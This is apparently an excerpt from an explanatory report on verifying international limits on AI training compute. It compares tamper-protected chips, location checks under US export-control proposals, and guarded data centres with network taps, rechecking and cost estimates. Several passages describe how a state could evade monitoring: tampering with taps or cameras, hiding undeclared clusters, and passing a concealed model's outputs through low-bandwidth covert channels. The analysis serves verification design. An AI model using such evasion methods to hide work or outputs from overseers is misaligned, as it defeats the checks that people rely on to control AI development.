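In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne still listed a tamper-evident enclosure first among their future projects. They mention a prototype that measures an AI chip's power use from outside, but power readings fall far short of a trustworthy count of FLOP. Aarne and Petrie expected existing tamper protection to be inadequate for high-stakes treaties, and they described hardware security as a less established science than cryptography. Physical attacks published in 2025 undermined attestation on commercial servers. Late that year, Scher and colleagues estimated that adequate on-chip mechanisms were still two to five years away, so the FlexHEG designers' goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 looks unachievable.

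### American export controls as a test

Location checks are closer to being deployed because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to verify where their chips are. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Timed replies would qualify, but so would "periodic" on-site audits, and Rehman objects that owners can prepare for an inspection if they know when it is coming. The bill concerns reporting only. The Center for AI Safety, which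 supports it, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. Its trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls that Nvidia's representatives, who put nothing in writing, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

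As of 4 December 2026 the bill was not law. In November lawmakers were considering it and two other chip-security bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

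Meanwhile, on 30 November, Nvidia announced on its own initiative that it would require "neocloud" companies (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but gave no start date. The software estimates the chips' location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also uses cryptography to check that the chips are intact, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the estimated number that smugglers took to China in two years.

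CSET's researchers compared five ways of checking location, including video inspections and inventory software. Team member Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This is good evidence on relative cost, but it comes from a model rather than a field trial, and the team judged the methods as tools against smuggling. Feldgoise also said that timed replies have serious limitations and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter.

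A rival state is a much harder opponent than a smuggler. A smuggler needs to make a profit, so a check that adds enough to the cost of each chip can end the business, but a state that wants a secret cluster may accept almost any cost. It has laboratories for extracting keys, controls the networks that carry the replies, and can shelter its engineers from prosecution. It also doesn't need to move chips far. A delay check can detect a chip smuggled from, say, Malaysia to China, but a state can hide one within 20 miles of its declared address.

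Export enforcement and treaty verification also have different standards of success. Feldgoise says export enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings, which it can do while missing many chips. Under a training limit as low as the draft treaty's, a Verifier could fail by missing a single cluster. Avellar and Grunewald still see export controls as a chance to test methods for later AI agreements. Such tests could record how often honest owners' chips fail to reply, which a treaty Verifier would need to know to decide when a missing reply is suspicious.

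## Choosing between protected chips and guarded data centres

Inspections and remote checks both rely on chips that a state can't alter unnoticed, and nobody has shown that an AI chip meets that standard. A Verifier could instead control who gets near the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that this can often replace advanced hardware. For example, to keep track of declared chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to check that none leave. States willing to admit inspectors could start doing this immediately.

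Access can help with a training limit too. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting a data centre into groups of, for instance, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. A group could answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would have to watch the cabling but wouldn't need to see any code. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the basic idea that limiting data flow can separate training from inference (running a finished model).

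This method works better for a high limit on training compute than for a low one. At the speed that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumes, 128 H100s would need about 125 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but only three months to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart were also fairly optimistic about protected hardware. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG, the enclosure with a guarantee processor, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But they judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research.

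### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats security features inside AI chips as one of six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work (thousands of chips running for months). Two others use separate devices. *Network taps* record the data that servers exchange, and sensors measure physical signs such as power use. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

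Baker and colleagues think that chip-based checks could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, because they give the closest view of the computation. But they have doubts about security, since one state may not trust the other's chip suppliers and several technical problems remain unsolved. States might also have to replace insecure chips already in use. Devices separate from the chips can work even if the chips are insecure, and their designers can put security ahead of speed.

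The separate devices aren't ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip-based and the device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. The two categories also overlap, since Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG as a kind of network tap and note that the strongest taps would require redesigned hardware next to the chip.

### Rechecking work without a chip that both sides trust

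Cankaya is firmer, recommending that researchers "strongly" de-prioritise AI chips that two rival states could both trust. In Cankaya's design, cameras, sensors or guards would continuously monitor who enters a data centre, which devices they touch and whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals.

1. A network tap reads all the data passing between a group of servers and the outside world, and computes hashes of it. The tap's circuits are fixed, so an attacker has no software to change.
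2. A glass splitter sends the hashes to both sides. The Verifier stores them. The Prover recomputes them from its own copy of the data to make sure that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
3. The Prover keeps the original data, along with a list of what the servers were doing at the time.
4. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The Prover has to load the matching data into an isolated set of computers in the same data centre.
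5. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each have their own computer there. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the original computation and tests whether the work followed the rules.
6. The computers compare their answers. A result leaves the room only if they agree, and both sides see it.

If the Prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the Prover may have lied about the work or the equipment may have failed, so the parties have to investigate. An exact repeat is possible only if the Prover has logged everything that affects rounding, such as the software version and the number of requests a chip handled at once.

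Neither side needs its own advanced AI chips for this. A simple computer that the Verifier trusts can pass the inputs to an untrusted AI chip while withholding the answer that the Prover claimed. Because the chip never receives that answer, it has to do the computation to produce a match.

Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of the work is the output of 100 chips, which would take about four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The Verifier could therefore probably catch a run of that size with 25 checks a day. Covering the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents would take about 375,000 checks a month. Shavit's sampling method needs a similar number for the same limit, 630,000 a month, but those checks are done by inspectors instead of computers.

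This works only if the Prover has to replace true records with false ones. A Prover could instead report honestly on everything that passes the tap, while training a forbidden model on chips it describes as idle. Baker and colleagues would look for such work by comparing the declared computation with the total implied by the site's power use. The comparison would have to be very precise, because a 10% error at a 100,000-chip site could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours.

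The Verifier could also try to erase hidden models. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the Verifier sends enough random numbers to fill a machine's entire memory and then asks for them back. The machine can return them all only if it has overwritten everything else. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has tried this on Nvidia H200s and warns that a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe.

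### Recording traffic at the boundary

A Prover that trains a forbidden model inside a guarded site still has to find a way to benefit from it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, focuses on this step. It proposes a device at the boundary of a data centre that would hash everything entering or leaving, to stop the Prover from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building.

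Hashing alone wouldn't be enough, because network messages contain technical fields in which a sender can hide information. The device would overwrite these fields with random numbers. If one side alone chose the numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

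The boundary device would make smuggling out a model much harder than smuggling out its answers. Cankaya thinks limiting hidden channels to less than kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, copying out a model with 100 billion eight-bit weights would take 25 years. But the same channel could carry almost 60 tokens (word fragments) a second at 17 bits each, so a Prover could keep the forbidden model inside the site and still receive its written advice.

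Training across several data centres creates another difficulty, because data supposedly sent to another site might be going to unmonitored chips. A reader commenting on the online version of Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* suggested monitoring every site in the run and checking that hashes of the data sent match hashes of the data received.

### The case for protecting the chips

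*AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's proposal for slowing AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it would place all new and existing chips in secure data centres that both the United States and China could audit. A serious weakness is that guards can watch only the sites they know about. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the reasons for thinking the plan feasible: about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with open projects.

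Whether the remaining 1% matters depends on the treaty. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, 1% is 500,000. A covert project with a fraction of those might well fall behind if everyone else were allowed to keep training larger models. But if the treaty limited training to 10²⁴ FLOP, an undeclared cluster of 1,000 would be enough to exceed the limit.

A compliance lock built into a chip would stay with the chip, so if the lock needed a new licence every few months, chips diverted to a secret site would eventually stop working. Tamper evidence alone would not help, because no inspector would examine those chips. The lock would need an enclosure that disables the chip when opened. If engineers learned to open the enclosure but destroyed two chips for every one they unlocked, a secret cluster of 1,000 chips would require 3,000. At $30,000 each, these would cost $90 million, which a determined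 state could afford. The lock would also do nothing about older chips or chips that a state made for itself without one.

States may also refuse to admit foreign guards. Harack and colleagues write that governments believe the transparency needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. The researchers also expect militaries and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work, and a permanent foreign presence would be hardest to accept there. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that built-in hardware could verify complex claims about AI without exposing sensitive information.

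Protected chips would spare a state from having foreign staff in its data centres every day. But a military might not find them easier to accept, since it would have to worry about who could shut down its chips.

### Seals on taps and cameras

Guarded sites would still need tamper evidence, but on different equipment. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* says the whole arrangement "critically relies" on the network taps. A Prover could try to replace a tap, run a cable around it or feed a camera old pictures. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident security cameras that outside parties could access. The speaker would combine these with attestation from the chips, so the two approaches are compatible.

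This equipment should be easier to protect than AI chips. Cankaya suggests that one tap could cover a few hundred chips used for inference. With 250 chips in each group, a 100,000-chip site would have 400 groups to protect. The simplest glass splitter is two fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If that isn't enough, inspectors could remove a splitter without warning and take it apart in a laboratory, since it is cheap to replace and stores no secrets.

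Having fewer devices also makes each one more important. If a Prover made one tap produce false but convincing records, the Prover could use all 250 chips in the group, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks. The Prover couldn't switch the tap off, because the Verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped.

What a tap can record also depends on where it is placed. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap can miss traffic below its own level of the network. A tap between racks, for example, does not record what chips in the same rack send to one another. Monitoring training therefore requires either a much larger guarded group or taps on the internal connections, which carry far more data and are harder to record.

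### Access, time and cost

| | Inspected chips | Remotely checked chips | Guarded sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access required** | Regular visits, or shipment of sampled chips to a neutral site | A network connection, and a visit when a chip stops replying | Permanent monitoring and the Verifier's devices inside the building |
| **What must be tamper-evident** | The chip, its key and its log | The chip or its enclosure, preferably with a response that erases the key | Taps, cables, sensors, cameras and the rechecking computers |
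| **What stays unseen** | Unregistered chips, and changes that leave no mark | Unregistered chips and, for location checks, short moves and the work itself | Undeclared sites, idle chips in secret use and small leaks |
| **Time to deploy** | Counting can start at once; Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years | Basic location software exists; protected chips would replace unprotected ones between late 2030 and late 2034 if work began in January 2027 | Counting and cameras can start at once; Cankaya wants taps within weeks or months, while Harack and colleagues expect data-centre checks to take a few years |

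Cankaya's timetable is a requirement for the design, not a forecast. Some evidence suggests that construction wouldn't take long. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could use proven technology to make data centres that protect AI models from advanced states. But those data centres are meant to keep outsiders from stealing or manipulating the owner's models, while a treaty site also has to keep the owner from cheating.

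If a treaty covered 4 million existing chips at $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $120 billion. If the parties instead waited until the old chips wore out or became obsolete, the only extra cost would be the added protection. At the 1–2% of the chip price that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable in typical cases, this would come to $1.2–2.4 billion. But waiting would leave the treaty without protected chips for years.

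Cankaya thinks that, to be politically and commercially acceptable, the added equipment must cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a site with 100,000 chips worth $3 billion, the limit would be $300 million, or ideally $30 million. For all 4 million chips, it would be $12 billion, or ideally $1.2 billion. Rodriguez and Cox give similar figures for *Plan A*, with single-digit billions for the initial hardware and perhaps 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre. These are targets and early estimates, since nobody has equipped a large site.

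Guards would cost extra. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, or $1 million a year if each costs $200,000. Ten posts at the 100,000-chip site would cost $10 million a year, or 0.3% of the value of the chips. At a site with 16 H100s, the size above which the draft treaty requires registration, one post would cost twice the value of the chips each year. Guarding is affordable only if states gather their chips into large sites. Protection built into chips costs about the same per chip whatever the size of the site, so it suits the small sites that remain.

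### Independent attack tests

Published attacks on commercial servers are not fair evidence that chip-based security is weaker than network taps, because attackers can buy those servers and study them for years, while the treaty taps hardly exist yet. Cankaya notes that nobody has built a fixed-circuit version of the component that removes hidden messages from network traffic.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written after employees of the major AI developers called in July 2026 for tools to pace AI development, describes a pilot of network taps and rechecking on a rack of H200s. Amodo has also reviewed the engineering work that this approach requires. According to *Fides*, an open-source software project that attempts some of that work, the review covered 17 tasks and graded four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. (That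 makes 18, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, reports from the same review that attack testing of the rechecking system had not started. Physical security, audits and ways to confirm that taps were installed correctly were all behind schedule, and a guarded site depends on all three.

Lucid is working on a test at a government-funded research institute in Europe. It is fitting verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, which will also do the institute's normal work. The equipment combines attestation by the chips with power measurements and network monitoring. It is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they are running. The institute's team will then try to defeat the system using methods that include forged attestations, false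 power readings and physical tampering. Lucid won't see the attack plan in advance, and Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

The project is due to last 18 months and has not yet reported any results. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%, which would be far too imprecise to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at a large site. Lucid says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

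Lucid sells verification technology, so the value of the test depends on the institute's independence. Amodo's article also says the attack team controls the test plan, but the article presents the two companies' work together, so it is not an independent source. Neither company names the institute.
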